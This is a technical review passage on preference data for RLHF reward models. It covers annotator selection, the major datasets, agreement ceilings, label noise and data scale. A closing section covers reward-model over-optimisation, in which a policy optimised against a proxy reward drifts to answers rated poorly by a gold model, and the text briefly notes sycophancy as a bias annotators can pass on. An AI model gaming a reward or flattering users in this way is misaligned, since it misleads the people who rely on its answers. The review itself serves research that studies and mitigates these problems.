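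Projects differ in how they choose their annotators. OpenAI screened candidates for InstructGPT partly on how often their rankings matched the researchers' own. Anthropic invited US workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. It found that about 20 of them had produced roughly 80% of the data, and assessed this group mainly on how sophisticated and varied their conversations were. The researchers expected good writers to be good judges, and writing was easier to check than choices between responses, according to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). The roughly 200 US annotators for NVIDIA's first HelpSteer data set took a course that ended with a test on 35 sample responses, according to *HelpSteer* (2023).

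The vendor and the developer also agree on written instructions, which can change what a label means. OpenAI told annotators to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness when they labelled InstructGPT's training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The reward model therefore learned from a different standard than the one OpenAI used to judge the result. Bai and colleagues mostly let workers decide what counted as helpful. For harmlessness, they asked workers to provoke the model and pick the *more harmful* of its two responses, so anyone who trains on those choices has to reverse them first.

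Instructions also determine which prompts are missing from the data. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) includes guidelines that tell annotators to skip requests for medical, legal or financial advice and requests for unsafe content. A reward model trained only on that data would have to extrapolate when scoring such requests.

Annotators often record how strongly they prefer a response. The HelpSteer3 scale runs from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better) and has no option for a tie. Anthropic used an eight-point scale, but Bai and colleagues dropped the comparisons with the weakest preferences and treated the rest as equal.

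Lambert advises collecting on-policy data, meaning responses from the model being trained or a closely related one, so data collection depends on the training schedule. Vendors book their workers weeks ahead, so a team whose model isn't ready may have to pay for comparisons of responses from a model it has little confidence in.

Even careful projects collected only a minority of their comparisons this way. By Stiennon and colleagues' counts, about 23% of the comparisons in their training data include a summary from a policy already trained with reinforcement learning. Anthropic updated its models roughly every week for about five weeks and collected 22,000 of its 118,000 helpfulness comparisons from them. It collected no harmlessness comparisons in that phase, so all of its harmlessness comparisons involve earlier models.

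Researchers without annotators can produce on-policy pairs automatically. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025), for example, describes sampling two responses from the current model and using PairRM, a published ranking model, to choose between them, so no human judges either response.

### The main data sets

Lambert writes that as of 2026 no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the method used to collect it. Lambert's lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* instead says that "very few" do, and names the HelpSteer sets as the best examples. Vendors' default contracts often forbid publication. The evidence on annotators therefore comes from a handful of projects, which may well have been more careful than most.

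Some of the largest public preference datasets contain few or no human judgements. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to score four responses to each prompt, because human comparisons were too expensive to collect at that scale. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) pooled 40 million pairs from more than 40 public sources into a set called SynPref-40M, and people verified a small part of it. Liu and colleagues used the human-verified labels to test the reward model and as examples to guide the language models that labelled or filtered the rest.

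| Data set | Size | Source of responses | Source of labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reddit summaries (2020) | 64,832 comparisons | OpenAI models at several stages of training, and Reddit users | Contractors, usually one per pair |
| InstructGPT (2022) | 33,207 training prompts, each with 4 to 9 ranked responses | OpenAI models | About 40 contractors, usually one per prompt |
| HH-RLHF (2022) | About 118,000 helpfulness and 44,000 harmlessness pairs | Anthropic models | Crowdworkers |
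| UltraFeedback (2023) | 63,967 prompts, 340,025 pairs | 17 models | GPT-4 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference (2024) | 7,118 pairs after filtering | Mostly NVIDIA models | 3 to 5 annotators per pair, from a pool of about 1,000 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference (2025) | 40,476 pairs | 17 models | 3 to 5 annotators per pair, from a pool of over 6,400 |
| SynPref-40M (2025) | 40 million pairs, 26 million after curation | Over 40 public data sets | Mostly language models |

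These sizes depend on what one counts. The figure for the Reddit summaries comes from *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) and is close to the total in Stiennon and colleagues' own list. Cui and colleagues report 92,858 pairs for the same project, presumably because they selected different published files. A conversation in HH-RLHF typically yields about four comparisons, so the dataset's 162,000 pairs come from around 40,000 conversations.

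The meaning of "human label" also varies. NVIDIA prohibited its HelpSteer3 annotators from using language models. Liu and colleagues let their annotators consult search engines and language models, and counted a label as human if a person made the final decision.

### How often annotators agree, and what that implies for accuracy

Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT's annotators agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, with a margin of error of 1.5 points. Random choices would agree 50% of the time. A second group, hired without the screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time, so there is no sign that the screening raised agreement. Annotators agreed 72% of the time on the Reddit summaries. Bai and colleagues found that their researchers and crowdworkers agreed on only 63% of about 320 comparisons.

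In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an earlier OpenAI project, researchers and annotators agreed 38% of the time on summaries and 44% of the time on a sentiment task. These lower rates aren't comparable with those for pairs, because the annotators picked the best of several responses, where chance agreement is below 50%.

Disagreement limits how accurate a reward model can appear. Suppose that a share $q$ of annotators would choose the more popular response in a pair. A perfect predictor always names that response, so it matches a single annotator's label with probability $q$. Two annotators agree with probability $q^2 + (1-q)^2$. If $d = 2q - 1$ is the majority's margin, which is 0 for an even split and 1 for unanimity, then

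$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1 + d^2}{2}, \qquad \text{best possible accuracy} = \frac{1 + d}{2}.$$

An agreement rate of 73% over all pairs means that the average of $d^2$ is 0.46. The best possible accuracy depends on the average of $d$, which the agreement rate limits but doesn't fix. Since $d$ lies between 0 and 1, it is never smaller than $d^2$, so its average is at least 0.46 and the best possible accuracy is at least 73%. The average of $d$ also can't exceed 0.68, the square root of the average of $d^2$, so the best possible accuracy is at most 84%.

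The lower limit applies if annotators are unanimous on 46% of the pairs and choose at random on the other 54%. The predictor then gets all of the first group right and half of the second. The upper limit applies if annotators split 84 to 16 on every pair.

When Stiennon and colleagues replaced one annotator's choice between summaries with the majority choice of three, agreement with the researchers rose from 72% to 77%. If every pair were either clear or a coin flip, the extra votes would have made no difference. If all pairs were equally uncertain, and researchers chose as another annotator would, agreement should have risen to about 78%. The observed 77% is close to that, which suggests that the ceiling for the summaries is nearer 83% than 72%. An error of a few points in either agreement rate would weaken this inference considerably.

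Ouyang and colleagues' reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by annotators whose labels were in the training data, and 69.6% of those made by other annotators. The first figure could be close to the highest accuracy possible, or about 11 points below it.

The ceiling also affects comparisons between benchmarks. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) lists PPE, a benchmark for reward models, as using single human labels for preference, while the HelpSteer3 test uses a majority vote. One of Liu and colleagues' models scored 70.6% on PPE's preference pairs and 93.7% on RewardBench, an older benchmark. Without the agreement rate for PPE's pairs, nobody can tell how much of that gap is due to the model.

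### Carelessness and real disagreement

The ceiling is the same whether annotators disagree because they click on the wrong answer or because they want different things. But collecting more labels per pair only cancels out random mistakes, and doesn't resolve conflicts like the one over the Pell Grant.

Stiennon and colleagues provide some evidence that many disagreements are not matters of taste. Their researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time overall, but about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed. Discussion helps people notice details they missed, such as an invented fact in a summary, but they may also defer to whoever argues best. The rise in agreement is therefore an upper limit on how much of the disagreement came from missed details.

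Unclear instructions are another cause of disagreement. In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) at NVIDIA measured agreement with a version of Cohen's kappa that counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. Kappa is 0 when people agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa for helpfulness ratings was 0.465 at first. The team then clarified points such as how to rate a response when the prompt itself is ambiguous, removed annotators who often disagreed with others, and kept the three closest ratings out of as many as five. Kappa rose to 0.706, and to 0.791 after they discarded the responses with the largest remaining disagreements. Overall, they excluded about half of all annotations.

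Not all of that increase reflects better judgement, because filtering out disagreement automatically raises agreement. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin et al., 2024) reports a kappa of 0.489 for the raw preferences on the same kind of data. Keeping the three closest votes and dropping pairs with a wide spread raised it to 0.843, and also dropping pairs with an average near zero raised it to 0.878. If five people vote 2, 2, 2, −2 and −3, this procedure keeps only the three 2s and records a 60–40 split as a unanimous preference. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 60–40 split corresponds to a reward gap of only 0.4, but a unanimous label pushes the gap as wide as training allows.

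The same filter applies to the 352 pairs that Wang and colleagues set aside for validation. Accuracy on those pairs therefore measures performance only on cases where people broadly agreed, but a policy will also have to handle cases where people disagree.

To find real differences of opinion, researchers need to know who gave each label. The surveys of early annotators were very small. Of the 19 InstructGPT annotators who responded, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and three quarters were under 35. Of the 21 respondents from the summarisation project, 45% were American and 30% Filipino. HelpSteer3 used annotators from 77 countries and regions, but 57% of those who worked on its general questions were in the United States and another 28% in Britain or Canada.

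PRISM, a data set built to study differences in people's preferences, contains judgements by 1,500 participants from 75 countries on responses from 21 language models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey of the statistics of RLHF, recommends it for studying how preferences vary between groups, because it records each participant's demographic and cultural background. Disagreement caused only by carelessness would have no consistent relation to that background. Researchers can test for such a relation in PRISM, but not in a data set that keeps only the winning response.

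A consistent difference between groups of annotators can have an ordinary cause. In HelpSteer3, annotators from one vendor, Scale AI, tended to call one response clearly better. Those from another, Translated, more often gave hedged judgements, and the most common average of their ratings was a tie. Wang and colleagues suggest that the vendors may train annotators differently, or that Translated's multilingual prompts were easier and the responses closer in quality. Someone who compared only the annotators' nationalities could mistake this for a cultural difference.

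### Biases in the labels

Length is the best-measured bias. Stiennon and colleagues trained models that wrote longer summaries than the human references. Controlling for length reduced the rate at which people preferred the models' summaries by about 5 percentage points, to about 65% for the larger model. Some of the preference for longer summaries may be legitimate, since a longer summary can cover more of the post.

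A second test in the same project comes closer to isolating the bias. Annotators made small edits to improve summaries, and other people then chose between the original and the edited version. They preferred the edited version 84.1% of the time overall, but only 76.4% when the edit had made the summary shorter. The gap suggests that people undervalue brevity, unless the shortening edits also tended to be weaker improvements.

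Careful data collection may reduce the influence of length on ratings. In the first HelpSteer set, helpfulness ratings had a correlation of 0.20 with response length. In HelpSteer2 the correlation was 0.08, so length accounted for less than 1% of the variation in ratings. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that verbosity influenced annotators less. But HelpSteer2 also used different prompts and stronger models, and a correlation can't show whether annotators preferred long answers or good answers tended to be longer.

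The order of the responses has a smaller effect, if it has one at all. In HelpSteer2-Preference, annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%, but Wang and colleagues note that stronger models may have written more of the second responses. Showing each pair in both orders to different people would settle whether order matters. In HelpSteer3, the average preference was −0.003 on a scale from −3 to 3, so annotators favoured practically neither position on average.

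Evidence on confident or authoritative-looking answers is weaker. Bai and colleagues told workers that lying isn't helpful, but did not expect them to do much fact-checking. They report that workers often preferred responses containing web links that didn't work, but give no rate. Instructions can also push annotators toward cautious answers. OpenAI told its annotators to reward humility about uncertain claims, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect this is partly why InstructGPT hedged on simple questions.

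Lambert lists sycophancy (flattery or excessive agreement with the user) among the biases that annotators can pass on to a model, but gives no effect size. One open question is whether the person who writes the prompt should also judge the answers, since that person has a reason to prefer agreement. The same worker did both in HH-RLHF. Users also did both in Arena Human Preference 140K, a recent dataset that *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026) describes as pairing people's conversations with their own preference judgements. Separating the two roles makes long conversations hard to collect, because the next message depends on which answer the judge chose.

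A bias in the labels can grow, shrink or disappear in the reward model, and the reward model can acquire a bias that no annotator had. Suppose annotators care only about accuracy, and the more accurate response is the longer one in 70% of pairs. Length alone then predicts 70% of their choices. If length is easier for the network to detect than accuracy, it may learn to reward length, even though no annotator preferred longer responses. Studies of annotators can't reveal such a bias, because it depends on what the network learns from their choices.

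## Experiments that vary the amount and quality of preference data

Researchers study what a reward model learns from a set of labels by training models on different data and comparing their accuracy. They measure accuracy on held-out pairs from the same data set or on an outside benchmark, and the two measures often give different results.

*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) is an early comparison of this kind. It used HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, votes from the LMSYS chatbot-comparison site, and SafeRLHF, a set of about 30,000 pairs on the safety of answers. The base models had 350 million to 7 billion parameters.

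Within a data set, training on more pairs generally raised held-out accuracy. Each doubling of the number of SafeRLHF pairs raised accuracy by 2.4 to 4.7%, a larger gain than for any other set. Larger base models gained less from extra data than smaller ones. HH-RLHF was more redundant than SafeRLHF. With some base models, a tenth of the HH-RLHF pairs gave over 95% of the final accuracy, while SafeRLHF always needed at least half.

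On RewardBench, an outside benchmark covering chat, safety and reasoning, training on more pairs often made no difference and sometimes lowered the score. Shen and colleagues report that reward models trained on 10,000 SafeRLHF pairs beat those trained on 140,000 HH-RLHF pairs. They presumably mean on the safety questions, since SafeRLHF led there at every sample size but HH-RLHF led on reasoning. Relevant pairs can therefore be more useful than 14 times as many less relevant ones, which is consistent with the ceiling that Aouad and colleagues derived from the number of relevant comparisons. However, 10,000 pairs may not be enough for a general-purpose reward model, which this result doesn't test.

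### Random label errors

Shen and colleagues also swapped the chosen and rejected responses in a random 30% of the training pairs. The reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their peak accuracy, and 14 of the 16 combinations of data set and base model kept at least 88%.

These percentages look better than they are, because guessing already gives an accuracy of 50%. If peak accuracy is 70%, a model that keeps 95% of it scores 66.5%, but one that keeps 79% scores only about 55%. The 79% came from a 7-billion-parameter model trained on HH-RLHF, so Shen and colleagues overstate the result when they call all four data sets "extremely noise invariant".

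Still, most of the models coped well, and a short calculation explains why. Suppose that a share $P$ of annotators prefers response $A$, and that each label then flips with probability $f$. A recorded choice favours $A$ if the annotator preferred $A$ and the label stayed, or if the annotator preferred $B$ and the label flipped:

$$P' = P(1-f) + (1-P)f = (1-2f)P + f.$$

If each label is flipped with probability $f = 0.3$, a response that was preferred 90% of the time is labeled as preferred 66% of the time. The majority preference stays the same as long as $f$ is below one half, so with enough data the reward model still ranks the responses correctly. The gaps between their rewards shrink, but this doesn't change accuracy, which depends only on the ranking.

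| True preference for $A$ | True reward gap | Recorded preference at $f = 0.3$ | Fitted reward gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 0.41 | 54% | 0.16 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 60% | 0.41 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 66% | 0.66 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 70% | 0.83 |

Shen and colleagues observed the same effect in trained models, whose predicted probabilities moved towards 50% as the flip rate rose. Calibration also improved, with the average difference between predicted and observed frequencies falling from 0.183 to 0.086 for UltraFeedback. This suggests that the model trained on the original labels was overconfident. The improved calibration is a weak argument for noisy labels, since a model that predicted 50% for every pair would have no calibration error.

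Random label errors also reduce accuracy when data is limited. For closely matched responses, flipping 30% of the labels shrinks the margin by which the majority prefers one response to 0.4 of its original size, while leaving each label about as random as before. A developer then needs about $1/0.4^2$, or roughly six, times as many comparisons to detect the margin, so 100,000 such pairs provide about as much information as 16,000 clean ones. This loss may barely affect accuracy if the data set is redundant.

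*Learning Where It Matters* (2026) reports a comparable decline for Dr.DPO, a variant of DPO for noisy labels. Its accuracy on HH-RLHF fell from 66.2% to 58.8% across five rates of random label flipping.

The lost confidence matters once a policy trains on the scores. When a gap shrinks from 2.20 to 0.66, a KL penalty with the same $\beta$ becomes over three times as large relative to the gap. Lowering $\beta$ only partly compensates, because large gaps shrink by a bigger factor than small ones. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) compressed the scores of a ground-truth reward without changing their order. A language model trained on this perfectly accurate reward did worse than models trained on less accurate rewards that separated responses more widely.

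### Systematic errors

The calculation assumes that a flip is equally likely for every pair. If the better response is the shorter one in half of the pairs, and annotators who favour length flip 60% of the labels in that half and none in the other, the overall flip rate is still 30%. But in the first half, a true preference of 0.9 for the better response becomes $(1 - 1.2) \times 0.9 + 0.6 = 0.42$, so most labels favour the worse response. A reward model that fits these labels well ranks half of the pairs wrongly, and training it on more comparisons of the same kind increases its confidence in those wrong rankings.

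Automatic labels can have this fault too. *CodeScaler* (2026), a paper on a reward model for computer programs, compared two labelling rules. One counted a program as good only if it passed every test, and the other accepted any program that passed more than 70% of them. The strict rule gave better results in reinforcement learning and in best-of-n. The looser rule's mistakes are all buggy programs labelled as good, so a reward model trained on them learns to tolerate bugs.

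Correct labels can mislead in the same way if the examples are unbalanced. In *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models* (2024), researchers trained reward models to recognise whether a video-game character had headed for the left or the right of two jump pads. For the right pad, a reward model that started from random weights became less accurate with more comparisons, falling to about 20%. The researchers suspect it learned a shortcut. Because 84% of the successful runs to that pad began at the same starting point, the model could have learned to reward short runs from there, whichever way the character went. A reward model built on the network already trained to control the character reached about 90% accuracy with only 100 comparisons.

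### The case for small, careful data sets

HelpSteer2 is the best-known evidence that a small data set can be enough to train a good reward model. Wang and colleagues trained the same base model, Llama 3 70B, on several data sets. The model trained on about 10,000 HelpSteer2 pairs scored 88.8% on RewardBench's main categories, while the one trained on HH-RLHF, which has about 16 times as many pairs, scored 73.9%. The gap was widest on hard chat questions, where the scores were 80.3% and 54.6%.

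The two data sets also differ in the kind of feedback they contain. HelpSteer2 has ratings of each response on five qualities, such as correctness and verbosity, and the reward model learned to predict those ratings, which carry more information than a choice between two responses. The ratings can't fully explain the better result, because the first HelpSteer set also has five per response, and the reward model trained on it scored only 66.1%. HelpSteer had one annotator per response and HelpSteer2 had at least three, but the extra annotators may not account for the whole difference, because HelpSteer also had narrower prompts and responses from a single weaker model.

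The ranking also depends on the test. On RewardBench's optional category, which draws on older preference data sets, the HelpSteer2 model scored 66.5% and the HH-RLHF model 68.8%. Wang and colleagues suggest that competing models do better there because their training data included other parts of the same data sets.

HelpSteer2-Preference removes the doubt about ratings, because Wang and colleagues applied the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss to 6,766 pairs and reached 91.5%. Giving more weight to strong preferences raised the score to 92.7%. Starting from a model trained on the helpfulness ratings, with some further tuning, raised it to 94.1%.

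The reward model started from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which scored 84.0% when simply asked to judge the pairs. Most of the ability was therefore present before the reward model was trained on any of the 6,766 pairs. Meta had trained that model's predecessor, Llama 3 70B Instruct, on 10 million examples of answers and preferences, so a data set like this can be small partly because Meta had already collected a much larger one.

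### The case for scale

Stiennon and colleagues found that doubling the number of comparisons raised validation accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, while doubling the size of the reward model raised it by about 1.8. Going from 10,000 comparisons to 2.9 million takes just over eight doublings, so at 1.1 points per doubling the gain would be about 9 points. Shen and colleagues cite Meta's Llama 2 project as evidence that accuracy keeps rising at 2.9 million comparisons. Meta measured how well its reward models agreed with the choices of its own annotators, and more data of the same kind is the natural way to improve that agreement.

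Liu and colleagues trained the Skywork-Reward-V2 series on 26 million curated pairs. Their results allow a more direct comparison because they tested these models and NVIDIA's HelpSteer2-Preference model on the same seven benchmarks. The last column below covers pairs in which the worse response has the more attractive style.

| Reward model | Preference pairs | RewardBench | Average of seven benchmarks | Style works against the better response |
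| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HelpSteer2-Preference, 70 billion parameters | 6,766, plus ratings | 93.9% | 71.6% | 47.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8 billion (Llama) | 26 million | 96.4% | 85.8% | 86.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 0.6 billion | 26 million | 85.2% | 70.9% | 54.8% |

On RewardBench, the 70-billion-parameter model scores almost as high as the best Skywork model in the table. Across all seven benchmarks, it is 14 points behind that model and barely ahead of one less than a hundredth of its size. When style favors the worse answer, it does slightly worse than guessing. Liu and colleagues also found that raising a RewardBench score from about 80 to over 90 brought no consistent gain on other benchmarks.

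Some of RewardBench's labels also favour models trained on certain data. An earlier Skywork model was trained partly on GPT-4 judgements. Wang and colleagues' best model scored within 2.2 points of it on hard chat questions labelled by people, but 11 to 19 points below it on those labelled by GPT-4.

The Skywork results depended on curating the data, not just adding more of it. In an early version of the project, adding 12 million uncurated pairs failed to improve on the starting reward model, which had trained on a small, carefully chosen set. Training on about 290,000 curated pairs, 1.8% of the mixture at the time, was enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters. Adding more curated data improved the results further.

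Human filtering contributed most of the improvement in the first round, raising the average score by 2.3 points, compared with 0.1 for filtering with language models alone. In a separate test, the same annotators labelled three subsets of pairs under different conditions. Their labels improved the reward model by 0.4 points when they saw only the conversation and the two responses, and by 3.2 points when they also had detailed guidelines, search engines and language models. Differences between the subsets alone had changed the score by up to 0.6 points, so the 0.4-point gain could easily be chance.

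HelpSteer2 shows that a strong base model can score well on one benchmark, RewardBench, after training on a few thousand reliable pairs. The Skywork results show that such a model can still fail on other tests, and that millions of pairs help if the bad ones are removed or corrected. The two conflict mainly over how much a high RewardBench score proves, and the Skywork comparison is more convincing on that point because it uses more tests.

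### Choosing which pairs to use

Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, found that discarding data can help. They trained a reward model on about 120,000 HH-RLHF pairs and ranked the pairs by the gap between the scores it gave the two answers. They then trained new reward models on the pairs with the largest gaps and used those models to train policies. With GPT-4 as the judge, they measured how often a policy's answer beat the preferred answer in the data set.

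| Policy | Win rate, all pairs | Best random subset | Best selected subset |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% (40% of pairs) |
| Llama 2 7B | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% (60% of pairs) |
| Mistral 7B | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% (50% of pairs) |

The reward models' plain accuracy hardly changed, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have missed the benefit. Lin and colleagues used the test results to pick the best of several subset sizes, which inflates the figures. But they did the same for the random subsets, and the selected subsets still did better by 6 to 9 points.

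The selection probably works by removing wrong labels. When GPT-4 relabeled 512 of the pairs, its labels matched the originals 83% of the time in the fifth with the largest gaps and less than half the time in the fifth with the smallest. But the method requires training a reward model on all the pairs before discarding any, so it supports cleaning a large data set and gives little evidence about whether a developer could have collected a small one instead.

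*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) recommends asking annotators about near-ties, the pairs that Lin and colleagues discard. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the information that a label gives about the reward gap is proportional to $P(1-P)$, where $P$ is the probability that the annotator prefers the first response. This product is 0.25 for an evenly matched pair and 0.09 for a 90–10 pair, so a label on the closer pair gives almost three times as much information. The advice holds if annotators' choices follow the model. In existing data, a small gap often indicates a bad label.

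Recently, developers have used close pairs whose labels they have reason to trust. *RightDiff* (2026) used 50,000 pairs to train a reward model that writes out its judgements. It then trained the model with reinforcement learning on 5,000 pairs that the model had judged correctly in two to six of eight attempts.

Choosing pairs during training may save far more labels. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) updated the reward model and the policy after every 64 comparisons, and used the reward model's uncertainty to choose which of the policy's new responses to compare. With fewer than 20,000 labels, their policy matched one trained on 200,000 labels for responses from the starting model. By extrapolation, they expect a thousandfold saving at a million labels. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro simulated the annotators' choices, so any errors in the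 labels, relative to the simulated preferences, were purely random. Labels from human annotators with a systematic bias, such as a preference for long answers, would be harder to learn from.

Recording how much annotators agree gives a smaller reduction in the data needed. *ResponseRank* (2025) used agreement to measure preference strength and matched ordinary training's RewardBench score with about 30% fewer preference pairs. Using annotators' own statements of how strong their preferences were gave no significant improvement.

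### Repeated passes over the data

Cohere's report on its language model, *Command A* (2025), warns that reward models memorise their data and suffer a "catastrophic collapse" in performance on a second pass. This matters to developers with few pairs, who may want to train on them several times. Cohere trained once on about 4 million lower-quality pairs and then once on about 350,000 better ones. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also advises a single pass. It describes a validation accuracy of 68–75% as good, and says higher figures may mean that the model has learned quirks of the annotation.

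Other teams had no such collapse. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) reported no significant fall in accuracy over five passes. Wang and colleagues used two passes for HelpSteer2. *ResponseRank* found that two passes worked best for predicting preferences in its own data set and three worked best for RewardBench.

One reason for the disagreement may be that the number of updates to the network in one pass varies widely. Based on Cohere's batch sizes, its single pass over the better pairs took about 22,000 updates. A pass over HelpSteer2 takes about 160, if each rated response counts as one example. Learning rates and base models also differed. "One pass only" is a sensible default for large data sets but probably too strict for small ones.

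Accuracy is also a poor way to detect overfitting. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) reports that accuracy on training and validation pairs rose almost together during the first pass over HH-RLHF. Longer training raised the scores of both chosen and rejected responses but barely changed the difference between them. Held-out loss is a better check because it also penalizes overconfidence.

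### Differences between training runs

Two reward models trained on the same pairs can differ because of the random numbers used in training. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) compared 25 reward models and found that they had similar accuracy on held-out data that resembled their training data, but diverged on unfamiliar data. Two models built on separately pretrained base models disagreed about the best of 16 responses more than half the time.

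*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten reward models that shared a frozen base model and differed only in the last layer. The variance of their scores for the same response ranged from 3 to 14. Some of that variance may be harmless, because a model can add a constant to every score for a prompt without changing which response it prefers. *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) therefore also gives the variance of the gap between two responses' scores, which averaged 2.37 on chat questions and 0.09 on reasoning questions. For chat, the standard deviation is about 1.5, and a shift of that size would turn an even prediction into an 82% preference.

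Because of these differences, a one-point gain from one data set over another may be luck if each was used for only one run. Repeating each run with several seeds guards against this, but not against errors that all the runs share. Small differences in validation loss also do not identify the safest model. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), the reward model with the highest loss was not over-optimised, while some with lower losses were.

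### What counts as a small data set

Researchers now train some reward models on very few examples. *C2* (2026) generated helpful and misleading grading criteria for 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs, which roughly tripled the number of training examples. An 8-billion-parameter model then averaged 78.5%, as good as using criteria written by a model four times its size. *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025) uses only a handful of examples to adjust a language model's internal activations, without changing its weights.

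Such methods depend on what the base model can already do. The video-game experiment shows this most clearly, because 100 comparisons were plenty for a trained network, while a network with random weights could get worse with more. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proves, for a simplified model, that even with unlimited data, a transformer given only choices between pairs in its prompt can't reliably adapt to people whose preferences differ from those in its training.

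The breadth of the prompts matters as much as their number. Wang and colleagues sorted HelpSteer2's candidate prompts into about 1,000 topics and sampled evenly from them, with extra weight on the most complex requests. Ten thousand pairs collected this way cover a far wider range of requests than ten thousand pairs about Reddit posts. Label errors also reduce a data set's effective size. For close pairs, random errors in 30% of the labels cut it to about a sixth.

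No single threshold separates small data sets from adequate ones. Seven thousand carefully made preference pairs can teach a strong 70-billion-parameter model to rank ordinary chat answers, but researchers who audited published reward models found that it took about 100,000 pairs to offset values inherited from the base model.

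## Experiments that optimise a language model against a reward model

Held-out accuracy measures a reward model only on responses collected in advance, but a policy in training can drift towards text that no test set contains. To measure the effect of this drift, researchers optimise a policy against a reward model and track the true quality of its responses as the reward model's score rises.

### A gold reward model in place of people

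Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) ran the best-known experiments of this kind in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as a gold reward model in place of human labels, which would have cost too much because the effects are small and fitting a curve takes many measurements.

They made 100,000 comparisons by drawing pairs of responses from the policy and marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They kept a tenth of the comparisons as a test set and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. The proxies stand in for the reward models that developers train on human labels. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and used the gold model only to measure the result.

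This design ignores any differences between the gold model and people. If annotators overrate long answers, the gold model has probably learned to do so too, and the experiment treats its inflated scores as correct. The labels also contained no random errors. The gold and proxy models all used the GPT-3 architecture, so they may share mistakes that the experiment can't detect. The gap between a proxy and human judgement is therefore probably wider than the one Gao and colleagues measured.

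One prompt from the experiment, the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", illustrates both over-optimisation and the limits of the gold model.

| Responses sampled | Content of the winning response | Proxy score | Gold score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A description of a tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 30,000 | A description of a pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

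The proxy gave the tornado a far higher score than the sponge, and the gold model correctly marked it down. But the gold model also scored the pothole above the usual answer, the sponge. Scores for single prompts are noisy, and the pattern becomes smooth only when averaged over many prompts.

### The fitted curves

Gao and colleagues measured optimisation by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$. They found that the average gold score, relative to the starting policy, follows

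$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ sets how fast quality rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly further optimisation reduces that gain. Both values depend on the method. The team chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$ and then tested it at up to 60,000, where it still predicted the gold score well. The formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at $d = 0$, so it can't be right for very small amounts of training.

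To find the peak for best-of-n, set the derivative $\alpha - 2\beta d$ to zero. This gives $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and a maximum gold score of $\alpha^2/4\beta$. With the illustrative values $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.15$, the peak is at $d = 2$ and the curve looks like this:

| $n$ | KL divergence | $d$ | Gold score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.50 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 0.60 |
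| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.57 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.40 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.00 | 0 |

Ten samples provide five sixths of the possible gain. The curve is flat near its peak, so a developer who goes moderately past it loses little. The peak's position depends heavily on $\beta$. If a better reward model lowers $\beta$ from 0.15 to 0.10, the peak moves from $n = 147$ to about 22,000 and its height rises from 0.6 to 0.9.

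For reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, where it equals $\beta d$. With $\alpha = 0.3$ and $\beta = 0.1$, again illustrative, the peak score is 0.74, where $d$ is about 7.4 and the KL divergence is about 55.

Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the policy and to over-optimise it. Best-of-n only selects among responses from the starting model, and its KL divergence grows with $\log n$. In reinforcement learning, each update changes a policy that earlier updates have already changed, and without a penalty the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. The two methods therefore need different KL limits. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score instead of KL divergence, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak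 gold score.

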